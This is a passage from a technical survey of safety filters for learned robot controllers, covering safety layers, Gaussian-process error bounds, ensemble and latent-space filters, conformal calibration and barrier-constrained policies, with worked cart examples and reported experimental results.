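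The bound's growth depends strongly on L. With L = 1, the bound after 20 steps is only 0.2, and with L = 0.8 it never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 0.05, however long the plan is. Planners can reduce the effective L with feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) does this by planning a correction at each step proportional to the gap between the measured and planned states. The plan must then leave part of the action range unused so that the machine can make these corrections.

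A barrier function filter does not necessarily avoid this growth by evaluating the model only at the current state, because the function h already contains a long prediction. In the cart's h = 10 − p − v²/4, the last term is the predicted distance for the whole braking manoeuvre, which takes two seconds from 4 m/s.

### The safety layer

An early approach avoided learning the full dynamics. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a small network g to predict only how an action changes a constrained quantity c, such as a position or a temperature:

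c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

The next value must not exceed a limit C. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the barrier filter's formula for a single constraint also gives the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal here. With several constraints, the formula assumes that at most one requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues called this correction a safety layer because it sits on top of the policy network.

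The layer predicts only one step ahead, so its correction can come too late when the system has inertia. Dalal and colleagues compensated by setting C some distance inside the real boundary. In one task, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9.

The cart would need a much larger gap because the linear model has no term for motion that continues without any action. For a cart coasting at 4 m/s, the model predicts no change in position. The designer would have to place C far enough before the wall for the cart to stop from its top speed. With a top speed of 4 m/s and a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s², C could be no higher than 5 m. The same limit would apply to slow carts, although a cart moving at 1 m/s needs only about 0.3 m to stop.

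In tests on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, the safety layer prevented every violation, while penalizing the agent for going near the boundaries did not. Dalal and colleagues also trained g on episodes in which the agent repeated one random action throughout. The network's predictions on held-out data became more accurate, but the safety layer performed worse. Prediction error depends on which actions the data contain, so a low error is a poor test of a safety model.

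The safety layer's protection has only been shown in experiments. It depends on the linear model being accurate and on the gap being large enough that inertia doesn't carry the machine across it. When Gronauer and colleagues later tested the layer on four other tasks, it performed inconsistently and was comparable to their own method only on a drone task.

### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

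Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, obtained a guarantee with a stated probability. They modelled the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near data and larger elsewhere. The central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

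|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β·σ(s, a)

for all states and actions at once, throughout learning. This generalizes the range for the cart's brakes, with β setting how many standard deviations the range covers.

The method then looks for a region that the system cannot leave under its current policy. If a Lyapunov function decreases at every step for every next state within the error bound, the system stays in the region and converges to its target. A computer can check this condition only at finitely many grid points, so Berkenkamp and colleagues require a slightly larger decrease at each point. This covers the states in between if the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous.

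The region grows in a cycle:

1. The agent starts with a policy that is known to be safe in a small region.
2. Among the actions whose worst plausible outcome stays inside the region, it tries the one with the most uncertain outcome.
3. The new measurement reduces σ for that action and for similar ones.
4. The algorithm updates the policy and computes the largest region that now passes the check.

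Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an idealized version of this algorithm never leaves the true safe region. After finitely many measurements, it also certifies at least as much as a comparison algorithm that knows the dynamics inside the safe region to within a small tolerance. The proof assumes the error bound, Lipschitz continuity, a suitable Lyapunov function and the initial safe policy. To justify the error bound, the designer must know a limit on how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics can be.

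They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell.

However, the theoretical value of β made learning slow, so they fixed it at 2. The error bound then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. Small risks at many states can add up, as they do over many steps, and the theorem no longer bounds the total risk.

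The grid also restricts this method to systems with few variables. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) applied similar error bounds to multi-step planning. It constructed confidence intervals around whole predicted trajectories and required each plan to end in a terminal safe set. Its guarantee is also probabilistic and depends on the statistical model being reliable.

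### Planning for every member of an ensemble

Neural networks can handle more data and more variables than Gaussian processes, but they don't come with a comparable error bound. A common substitute for the bound is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. Where their predictions differ, at least some of them must be wrong.

Gronauer and colleagues use five networks in a predictive safety filter. The filter accepts an action only if a single plan keeps the system within its limits in all five networks' predictions. If the networks estimate the cart's braking at 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 2 m/s², the plan has to work even at 1.5. In their experiments, filters with more networks had fewer violations on average. But they can be more conservative, because a single inaccurate network can rule out safe actions.

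The method also fails if all the networks are too optimistic, for example if all five estimate the cart's braking at above 1.7. Its safety argument assumes that the ensemble's predictions cover the real trajectory, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks, starting from 8,000 samples that a cautious controller had collected. It produced far fewer violations than competing methods but did not eliminate them. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20 per cent, reduced violations about tenfold and eliminated them on the pendulum task. A longer planning horizon sped up learning but led to more violations, as we would expect if prediction errors accumulate.

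The filter sometimes failed to find a plan, usually in at most 2 per cent of steps, but in about 39 per cent in the worst case, a robot arm task. When this happened, the system followed the rest of its previous plan, and after enough failures in a row the filter replaced the hard constraints with penalties. The theoretical guarantee is therefore conditional, and safety in practice is supported only by measurements.

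### A barrier filter for surgical robots

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, combine learned dynamics with a barrier function to keep surgical instruments out of forbidden zones, such as the area around a blood vessel. Their model is a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that outputs the state's rate of change. This suits a barrier function, whose inequality depends on that rate.

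To allow for model error, they add a margin to the barrier inequality:

∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a) − |∇h(s)|·E ≥ −κh(s)

Here f and g come from the learned model, and E is the largest error measured in the predicted rate of change. Another adjustment accounts for errors in the state itself. A second barrier function keeps the robot within a fixed distance of states in the demonstrations, because the model may be unreliable elsewhere.

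For the cart, the error in acceleration is at most 0.4 m/s². With κ = 1 and h = 10 − p − v²/4, the margin for this error lowers the limit on acceleration from 2h/v − 2 to 2h/v − 2.4. At p = 4 and v = 4, the filter must brake at 1.4 m/s² or more instead of 1. But at h = 0 it would have to brake at 2.4 m/s², which is outside the cart's range of actions. At 4 m/s, the filter runs out of permitted actions once h falls below 0.8. The designer would therefore also have to define h to account for the braking that the error could cancel. The surgical robot largely avoids this problem because its actions are velocities, so its controller can command it to stop without planning a braking distance.

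Hu and colleagues' theorem gives a deterministic guarantee that the filter keeps the robot safe if it starts in a safe state. The proof requires E to bound the error everywhere the robot may go. But E is only the largest error in the transitions they measured, and staying near the demonstrations does not guarantee that no larger error occurs. A Lipschitz bound on the error could provide that guarantee, but the theorem does not include one.

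The measured errors also depended heavily on the policy. With the filter on, the largest errors averaged between 0.005 and 0.07 for the two learned policies, but between 0.4 and 1.3 for a controller that followed a planned path. A value of E measured with one policy may therefore be far too small for another.

In simulation, Hu and colleagues tested the filter with a reinforcement learning policy, an imitation learning policy and the path follower. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot entered a cylindrical forbidden zone, first without the filter and then with it. Each figure is based on 60 runs.

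| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation learning | Path follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | 50% → 0% | 58% → 12% | 92% → 17% |
| Retrieve gauze | 72% → 0% | 75% → 18% | 98% → 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 98% → 0% | 100% → 5% | 100% → 0% |
| Move a block between pegs | 57% → 0% | 100% → 10% | 68% → 8% |

With a spherical zone, the filtered rates were between 0 and 7 per cent. The filter helps, but if the guarantee had held in these experiments, every rate would have been zero. The filter can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. With the imitation learning policy and the cylindrical zone, the robot picked up the needle without a collision in only 12 per cent of runs. It collided in 5 per cent, and in the remaining 83 per cent it avoided a collision but failed to pick up the needle.

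On a real surgical robot, the reinforcement learning policy entered the forbidden zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. With so few trials, the true rate of entry with the filter could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

Hu and colleagues limit the robot to a fixed distance from the demonstrations. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead use their learned model's uncertainty to decide where the agent may go, and they expand this region during training. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a dynamics model, a safety filter and a control policy. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no equations of motion.

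The model is an ensemble of seven networks. A state-action pair counts as certain if disagreement between the networks is below a threshold. The filter has to keep the system in the set of pairs that are both certain and safe. Certainty is required because the model might wrongly predict safety in a region without data.

The filter is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and it trains only inside the model, where its mistakes do no damage. It earns a reward of 1 for every step in the safe and certain set. If the system leaves this set, the simulated run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. A run that ends after T steps therefore has a total discounted reward of

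(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

This value rises with T, from about −81 at T = 10 to 0 at T = 69 and +73 at T = 200, so the filter learns to postpone leaving the set for as long as possible. Because failure and uncertainty carry the same penalty, a filter for the cart would learn to brake before the cart reached a speed missing from the data, just as it would before the wall.

At each step, the filter outputs a linear inequality that separates allowed from forbidden actions, and the system takes the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. A barrier function produces the same kind of inequality, but here the filter learns the coefficients and encodes them in a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. The direction of u determines which side of the boundary is allowed, and a greater length forbids more actions. For the cart, u is a single number, and u = −0.75 means the acceleration can be at most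 −1 m/s². Training also penalizes the length of u so the filter doesn't forbid actions unnecessarily.

The filter has to correct many different policies, so in about half of the simulated runs the proposed actions come from the current policy with added noise, and in the other half they are pure noise. In the simpler of the two test tasks, 30 per cent of runs start from states 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, where a correction may still help. Another 65 per cent start from states in high-reward runs, because an overly strict filter would do the most harm there.

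Once the filter stops improving, the control policy trains with the filter on, both in the model and in the real environment. Some of the new data come from the edge of the certain set. After the ensemble trains on them, its predictions agree over a larger area, so the next filter can allow more. For example, if the cart's initial data contain only speeds up to 2 m/s, the first filter keeps it near that speed. Driving near 2 m/s produces data that make slightly higher speeds certain, so the next filter permits them. Each round trains a new filter and policy from scratch but keeps the data from earlier rounds.

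Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In CartPole, which has four state variables and one action, a cart balances a pole and must reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions learns to walk.

On CartPole, no Dyna-SAuR training run had more than one failure. On both CartPole and Walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods: one that learns a similar filter by interacting with a simulator, a model-based method without safety measures, and PPO-Lagrangian. Among the methods with safety measures, Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. The method without safety measures earned more on both tasks.

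The certain set grew as intended on CartPole, where the initial data were far from the goal. It grew less on Walker, and the reward stagnated. Eisele and colleagues list the difficulty of expanding the set in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The filter did not learn to work reliably without the compact encoding of the inequality. Without the penalty on strictness, it still protected the CartPole system, but the policy earned less reward. Starting all simulated runs from the task's normal starting states led to more failures.

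The failure counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection. That collection took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, which is 100 times as many as the agent takes in the real environment in one round of training. Stabilizing controllers collected the data, with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one. The comparison methods received the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair in this respect. On a real robot, any failures during this phase would also do damage.

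Dyna-SAuR's safety has been measured but not proved. Random disturbances in its setting have no upper limit, so even its formal goal is only to avoid failure with high probability over a limited number of steps, and no theorem shows that the learned filter achieves this. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

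Agreement between networks does not guarantee this accuracy. If all seven learned only from gentle braking, they could all predict that the cart's brakes deliver 2 m/s². The filter would then treat p = 5.5 at 4 m/s as both safe and certain. A few full-braking tests far from the wall would reveal the error, but someone has to know to run them. A world model built from camera images has another source of error, because it has to infer the state that Dyna-SAuR receives directly.

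## Can a hard constraint hold when the agent sees only images?

Every filter described so far takes the state as a list of numbers, such as the cart's position and speed. A robot that works from camera images has to infer the state, and for some constraints it is unclear which numbers the state should contain. Suppose a robot arm must not spill an open bag of candy. A person can recognize a spill in a photograph, but equations for the bag, the candy and the gripper would be extremely hard to write. Latent safety filters learn the state, the dynamics and the constraint from recorded images, and apply reachability analysis to what they have learned.

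### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) combines four learned components. The first two form a world model, which compresses images into a latent state z (544 numbers in one experiment) and predicts how z changes.

1. The encoder computes z from the current images and the previous prediction.
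2. The transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
3. The classifier ℓ(z) outputs a positive number for a safe situation and a negative one for a failure. It learns from recorded images that carry a "safe" or "failed" label.
4. The safety value function V(z) estimates the lowest value of ℓ that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible.

The classifier replaces the margin in the safety Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning uses the discounted form of that equation to train V and a backup policy meant to keep V high. This training uses only futures that the world model generates, which researchers call its imagination, so the robot spills nothing further while it learns. Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation. In one experiment, runs lasted only 25 steps because longer predictions drift from the data.

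When the robot is in use, its policy proposes an action and the transition model predicts the next latent state ẑ′. The robot takes the proposed action if V(ẑ′) > ε and the backup policy's action otherwise. In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.4 in their manipulation tasks to allow for errors.

The first test of the method used a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. Compared with the exact solution, the filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. The backup policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable, and a version trained on the true state did so from 246.

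In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, but toppling one counted as a failure. The policy, which had trained with a penalty for toppling, failed in 36 per cent of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent, and the robot completed the task in all the other runs. With a filter based on expected future cost, as in a CMDP, the robot failed in 28 per cent. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22 per cent, but the robot left the task unfinished in 70 per cent.

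The physical task was to lift the bag of candy without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 spills. Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately unsafe policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag. This policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single piece. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere between about 8 and 55 per cent.

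The filter also prevented spills from bags of other colors, but not from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents all the bags similarly, while the transition model has learned only how the original bag moves. They say that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

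### When the latent state leaves out what matters

A single image of the cart shows its position but not its speed. At p = 7, the cart can still stop from 3 m/s but not from 4 m/s. If z contains only the position, it is the same in both cases, and so is the filter's decision. To protect a cart with a top speed of 4 m/s, the filter would have to brake at p = 6 even when the cart is moving slowly. Two successive images would reveal the speed, but the encoder might still discard it. World models are usually trained to reconstruct images or predict later latent states, and neither goal guarantees that z keeps the information safety depends on.

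Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, demonstrated the problem using a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when it had only color images, but lifted it every time when it also had an infrared camera.

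The robot needed the infrared camera only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only color images but had to reconstruct both color and infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The color images still revealed little about the temperature, but the model had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax.

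In another task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice, so the images showed a spill only once it had happened. The camera-based model had predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues therefore used conformal calibration to lower the filter's threshold. They recorded 50 spills and chose a threshold that would have let through only about 12 per cent of them. If new spills resemble the recorded ones statistically, the chance of accepting one is also about 12 per cent.

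In the test, the robot spilled rice in 14 per cent of runs with a full bottle, close to the target. But the filter blocked 82 per cent of the harmless attempts to pour from an empty bottle. With a touch sensor, which helps show whether the bottle is full, the spill rate was the same and the filter blocked only 40 per cent of the harmless attempts.

Calibration cannot always compensate for missing information. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system that has a visible coordinate x₁ and a hidden coordinate x₂. The latent state contains only x₁, and the system is safe while 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ grows exponentially, by a factor of e every second. If x₂ starts at 0, the system is safe forever. If it starts at 0.01, the system becomes unsafe after about 4.6 seconds. In both cases the latent state stays at 0 and the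 model predicts it perfectly, so no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can detect the failure.

This proof needs a hidden quantity that is unstable and can reduce safety without limit. If the hidden part of the state stays within bounds, a barrier function on z can still protect the real system, up to two margins:

true safety ≥ −(Lγ/κ + D)

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of z, L is the steepest slope of the barrier function, and κ sets how fast the barrier function may fall. D, which Mootz and colleagues call the fiber defect, is the largest drop in safety between states that share a latent state. For the cart in the single photograph, D is the stopping distance from top speed, which is 4 m. A designer can try to move the barrier inwards by both margins, but must then check that the barrier condition still holds. Measuring γ alone is not enough.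 When Mootz and colleagues tested learned encoders on a cart-pole system, they could tell which encoders had a useful bound from the fiber defect but not from the model error.

### When the model predicts safety without data

The filter can fail even if the encoder keeps everything relevant, because the transition model has to predict situations that are missing from its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car and a forbidden zone that never appeared in the training data. When the car drove into the zone, the model's next prediction placed it somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions would treat driving into the zone as harmless.

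Their method, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a second kind of failure. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and a score u measures how much the networks disagree, after removing the part they attribute to randomness in the system. The margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), c(u_max − u)}

where c is a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds u_max. The value function therefore learns to avoid states that lead to either, much as Dyna-SAuR does with a directly measured state.

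Seo and colleagues set u_max by conformal calibration on recordings held out from training. This limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how often the model is wrong when the networks agree.

The filter was tested on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

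| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last variant had the fewest failures but often kept the robot from finishing. Seo and colleagues also tried a filter that learned only from successful runs and treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous. It failed in 28 per cent of runs, so recordings of failures were useful here.

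### Choosing the constraint during use

The classifier determines where failure begins, so its errors carry over to V. If a classifier placed the cart's wall at 10.2 m instead of 10 m, even a filter with a perfect world model would let the cart hit the real wall at about 0.9 m/s. An engineer could correct this with a 20 cm buffer, but a latent classifier's output is not in metres, so it is hard to know how large the buffer should be. The original filter also needs a new value function for every new constraint.

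*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier with a measure of similarity. The user supplies an image of an unwanted outcome, such as objects lying in the wrong part of a table, and the filter keeps the robot away from latent states that are too similar to that image. The value function takes both the current state and the encoded image as inputs. During training, any image from the data can serve as the constraint, so the filter doesn't need retraining when the user picks a new image.

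In a simulated driving task, a filter based on similarity between the raw latent states classified 48 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network on examples with known positions, so that similarity reflected distance. This reduced the error to 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. In runs from states where failure was avoidable, AnySafe kept the car safe 92.4 per cent of the time and the fixed-constraint filter 90.8 per cent.

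Conformal calibration uses pairs of images that a user considers equivalent to set the similarity threshold for failure. When the calibration data defined failure as coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of a point, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

When AnySafe was tested on a real robot that swept small objects across a table, the objects came closer to the forbidden region than the user allowed in less than 2 per cent of recorded states. However, AnySafe assumes that the constraint image comes from the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) has a similar aim but uses constraints expressed in language.

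### Correcting actions smoothly

The filters described so far either accept an action or replace it completely. Replacing it can prevent a spill but leave the bag on the table, because lifting the bag is not part of the backup policy's objective. A barrier filter would change the action only as much as necessary, and in principle V can serve as the barrier function. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why ordinary latent value functions fail in this role.

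One problem is that a classifier's output jumps abruptly from safe to failed. Suppose ℓ is 1 before the cart's wall and −1 beyond it. Then V is 1 in every state from which the cart can still stop. A barrier condition might allow V to fall by at most 7.5 per cent per step, but speeding up and braking both leave V at 1 until a crash is about to become unavoidable. The filter therefore makes no early correction and brakes fully at the last moment.

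Penalizing steep slopes in ℓ during training remedies this and requires no extra labels. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the dynamics and the discount factor, the maximum slope of V is at most a constant times that of ℓ. A smooth classifier therefore yields a smooth value function. In a driving simulation, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in ℓ from 1.2 to 0.17.

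The other reason is that V usually trains only on the backup policy's behavior. If that policy never grasps the bag, the training data contain no examples of safe or unsafe grasps. Nakamura and colleagues therefore generate half of the imagined runs with the task policy. During use, their filter, LatentCBF, samples thousands of actions, keeps those that meet the barrier condition, and selects the one closest to the proposed action.

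The candy bag experiment included 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled candy in 62 per cent of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38 per cent. A switching filter prevented every spill but did not increase safe lifts, because the robot stalled in 62 per cent of trials. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised the share of safe lifts to 80 per cent, the best result on the task. However, zero spills in 60 trials is still consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5 per cent.

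### Adapting when predictions prove wrong

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a case in which UNISafe's networks agreed on a wrong prediction. A simulated car entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The uncertainty score barely changed, and the car crashed.

Another existing filter, ACoFi, failed too. It is designed to become stricter when the value function's estimate turns out higher than the one computed a step later (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*). But both estimates come from a value function trained in the same faulty world model, so they can match and still be wrong.

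After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, then searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest V. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over. The ball grows when errors exceed its radius and shrinks when they stay inside, so the filter interferes less when the model is accurate. A calibrated upper limit on the radius keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing real.

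In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested the method on a robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Over 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws with four filters. When the images arrived ten frames late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failed throws as theirs did.

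The method reacts only after an error has appeared, and its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the ball's radius but does not guarantee the robot's safety. With the settings for the tomato task, there is at least a 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than a certain fraction of steps, which is 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, the limit is 62 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal note that this may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

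### How many safe actions does the filter refuse?

A filter can reduce failures by rejecting almost every action, so its failure rate means little without a measure of conservatism. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calculate how much conservatism a latent state makes unavoidable. They group recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions. The "overlap" is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

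In the grid cart example, suppose z contains only the distance to the wall, and the agent speeds up at distance 3. Speeding up is safe from speeds 0 and 1 but leads to a crash from speeds 2 and 3. All four transitions share a cell, so a filter that refuses the two unsafe ones must also refuse the two safe ones. If z also contained the speed, each transition would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero. Mootz and colleagues prove that if a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard, it must refuse at least the overlap.

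They compared three places where the safety labels can enter:

- a classifier trained on the latent state of an unchanged world model;
- a world model that trains on the labels along with its usual task;
- a separate encoder for the filter, trained only on the labels.

In the test, a planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block visible only to the camera. The researchers calibrated every filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. The last two columns of the table come from running the planner with each filter.

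| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts; block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1%; 3% |
| Joint training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0%; 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6%; 1% |

The filter with a separate encoder was the least conservative by a wide margin, and the planner reached as many goals with it as without a filter. However, the ball touched a wall more often than with the other two filters, so it was not the safest. The other two stopped the ball before it reached a goal in more than 60 per cent of episodes, which also kept it from hitting anything. Without any filter, 37 per cent of episodes ended at a wall and 11 per cent at the block.

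The overlap depends on how finely the latent states are grouped. With twice as many groups, it fell to about 85 per cent for the unchanged world model and 37 per cent for the separate encoder. The ranking of the two designs stayed the same, but the study covers only one environment and one world model.

The column on block hazards also shows that a calibrated filter can meet its average target even when it cannot detect one type of danger. The unchanged world model's latent state contained almost no trace of the block. Its filter still met the 2 per cent target because most hazards involved walls, but it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused.

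### What "hard" can still mean

A latent safety filter's constraint is still hard in the sense that the filter applies its rule at every step, regardless of reward. But the rule uses V(z), a learned estimate, so the candy can spill even if V(z) stays above its threshold the whole time.

Calibration can add a probabilistic guarantee for part of the system, such as a limit on the chance of accepting a hazardous action. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee, which limits a long-run error rate, as soft. The errors that calibration allows add up over a run, as they do with a shield that limits the risk of each step.

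The evidence for the whole robot's safety is a measured failure rate, such as 4 spills in 15 runs or none in 60. That rate applies only to the task, policy and conditions tested, and even a stiffer bag can change it. A conventional filter can enforce a constraint with a stronger guarantee where sensors measure the relevant state directly and engineers know the dynamics, as with an arm's joint limits. The latent filter can then handle only the constraints that nobody knows how to write down.

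## Can a policy be built so that it cannot leave the safe region?

A safety filter corrects a policy from outside. Some researchers instead build the constraint into the policy, so that it can only output actions that satisfy it. This is easiest when the policy's output is itself the motion. Roboticists call such a policy a dynamical system. It is a function f, often a neural network, that outputs a velocity for each position x:

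dx/dt = f(x)

Following the velocities given by f from any starting point produces a trajectory. Engineers often fit f to a few demonstrations, and a robot arm can then continue its task after a push moves it off course. Because f is both the policy and the dynamics, a barrier condition on f involves no model error, at least until a real machine has to follow the trajectory.

### A speed limit that falls to zero

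Suppose x is a single number that must not exceed 1. With h = 1 − x and a rate of κ = 2, the barrier condition limits the velocity to 2(1 − x), so the policy outputs

dx/dt = min{f(x), 2(1 − x)}

If the network outputs 0.8 at x = 0.9, the cap reduces it to 0.2. At x = 0.5 the cap is 1, so 0.8 passes unchanged. The distance to the limit can shrink no faster than e^(−2t), so a trajectory that starts below 1 stays below 1 whatever the network's weights are. A similar condition enforces a lower limit. With both conditions on every coordinate, all trajectories that start inside a box stay there, even if they never converge.

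A computer applies the velocity in discrete time steps. With steps of length 0.1, the state moves from 0.9 to 0.92, and each later step covers at most a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit. A step of length 0.6 would instead move the state to 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.02, which violates the limit. At the capped velocity, a step of length τ multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − 2τ, which is negative when τ is above 0.5. The guarantee therefore holds only if the step length is at most 1/κ.

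### Barriers that a user teaches by hand

*Learning Barrier Functions for Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamical Systems* (Saveriano and Lee, 2020) applies this idea to a robot arm with several flat barriers. Each barrier is a linear function h(x) = n·x + a, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to a plane, so h is the distance from the plane.

The user shows the robot where the planes are by guiding the arm along the edge of the permitted region. In three dimensions, the algorithm fits a plane as soon as it has three points and treats the side with the goal as allowed. Later points near the plane can refine it, while the algorithm uses points well inside the allowed region to fit a new plane. If the user pushes the arm through a plane, the algorithm deletes that plane.

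While the robot plans its motion, the method adds the smallest velocity correction that satisfies all the barrier conditions. Saveriano and Lee prove that the trajectory then stays in the region, as long as such a correction exists and the directions of the barriers in force at any moment are linearly independent. The correction can be computed with a formula, which took 0.2 milliseconds in a two-dimensional test, compared with about 10 milliseconds for a numerical optimizer.

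The proof holds even if the original motion is unstable. In one simulation, the method confined the system dx/dt = 2x, whose trajectories otherwise move away from the origin forever. When the original motion converged to a goal inside the region, the corrected motion did too.

Flat barriers can only enclose a convex region, one without dents or holes, so the region cannot surround an obstacle in the middle of the workspace. A plane that separates the robot from the obstacle may also block the robot from its goal, and the robot then stops at the plane.

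### Constraining the network's weights

Hu and colleagues used a neural ordinary differential equation to model a surgical robot, and this kind of network can also serve as a dynamical-system policy. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the barrier condition to the network's weights instead of its output.

Suppose the last layer of the one-dimensional policy multiplies a hidden value z by a weight w. If z = 1.6 and w = 0.5 at x = 0.9, the velocity is 0.8. For the same x and z, the condition wz ≤ 2(1 − x) requires w ≤ 0.125. The condition is linear in the last layer's weights for any given state, so a quadratic program can find the permitted weights closest to the current ones. Xiao and colleagues prove that the trajectory never violates the constraint if the weights meet this condition in every allowed state.

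Weights in earlier layers affect the velocity nonlinearly, which would make the program much harder to solve. Xiao and colleagues therefore let these weights change gradually and constrain their rate of change, which is like controlling a cart through its acceleration. With this approach, the initial weights must already produce a velocity under the cap. The method can also constrain the network's inputs. In each case, the chosen weights or inputs must be able to influence every output that the constraint depends on.

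In the one-dimensional example, changing w has the same effect as capping the output. The method's advantage is that the constraint can be applied anywhere in the network, during both training and use.

### Checking the rest of the trajectory

The barriers so far use only the current position. They can slow a robot that would have passed an obstacle safely, and they can leave it stuck in front of one. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, instead use the whole future trajectory. Their value function is

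V(x) = the smallest margin h along the trajectory that f produces from x

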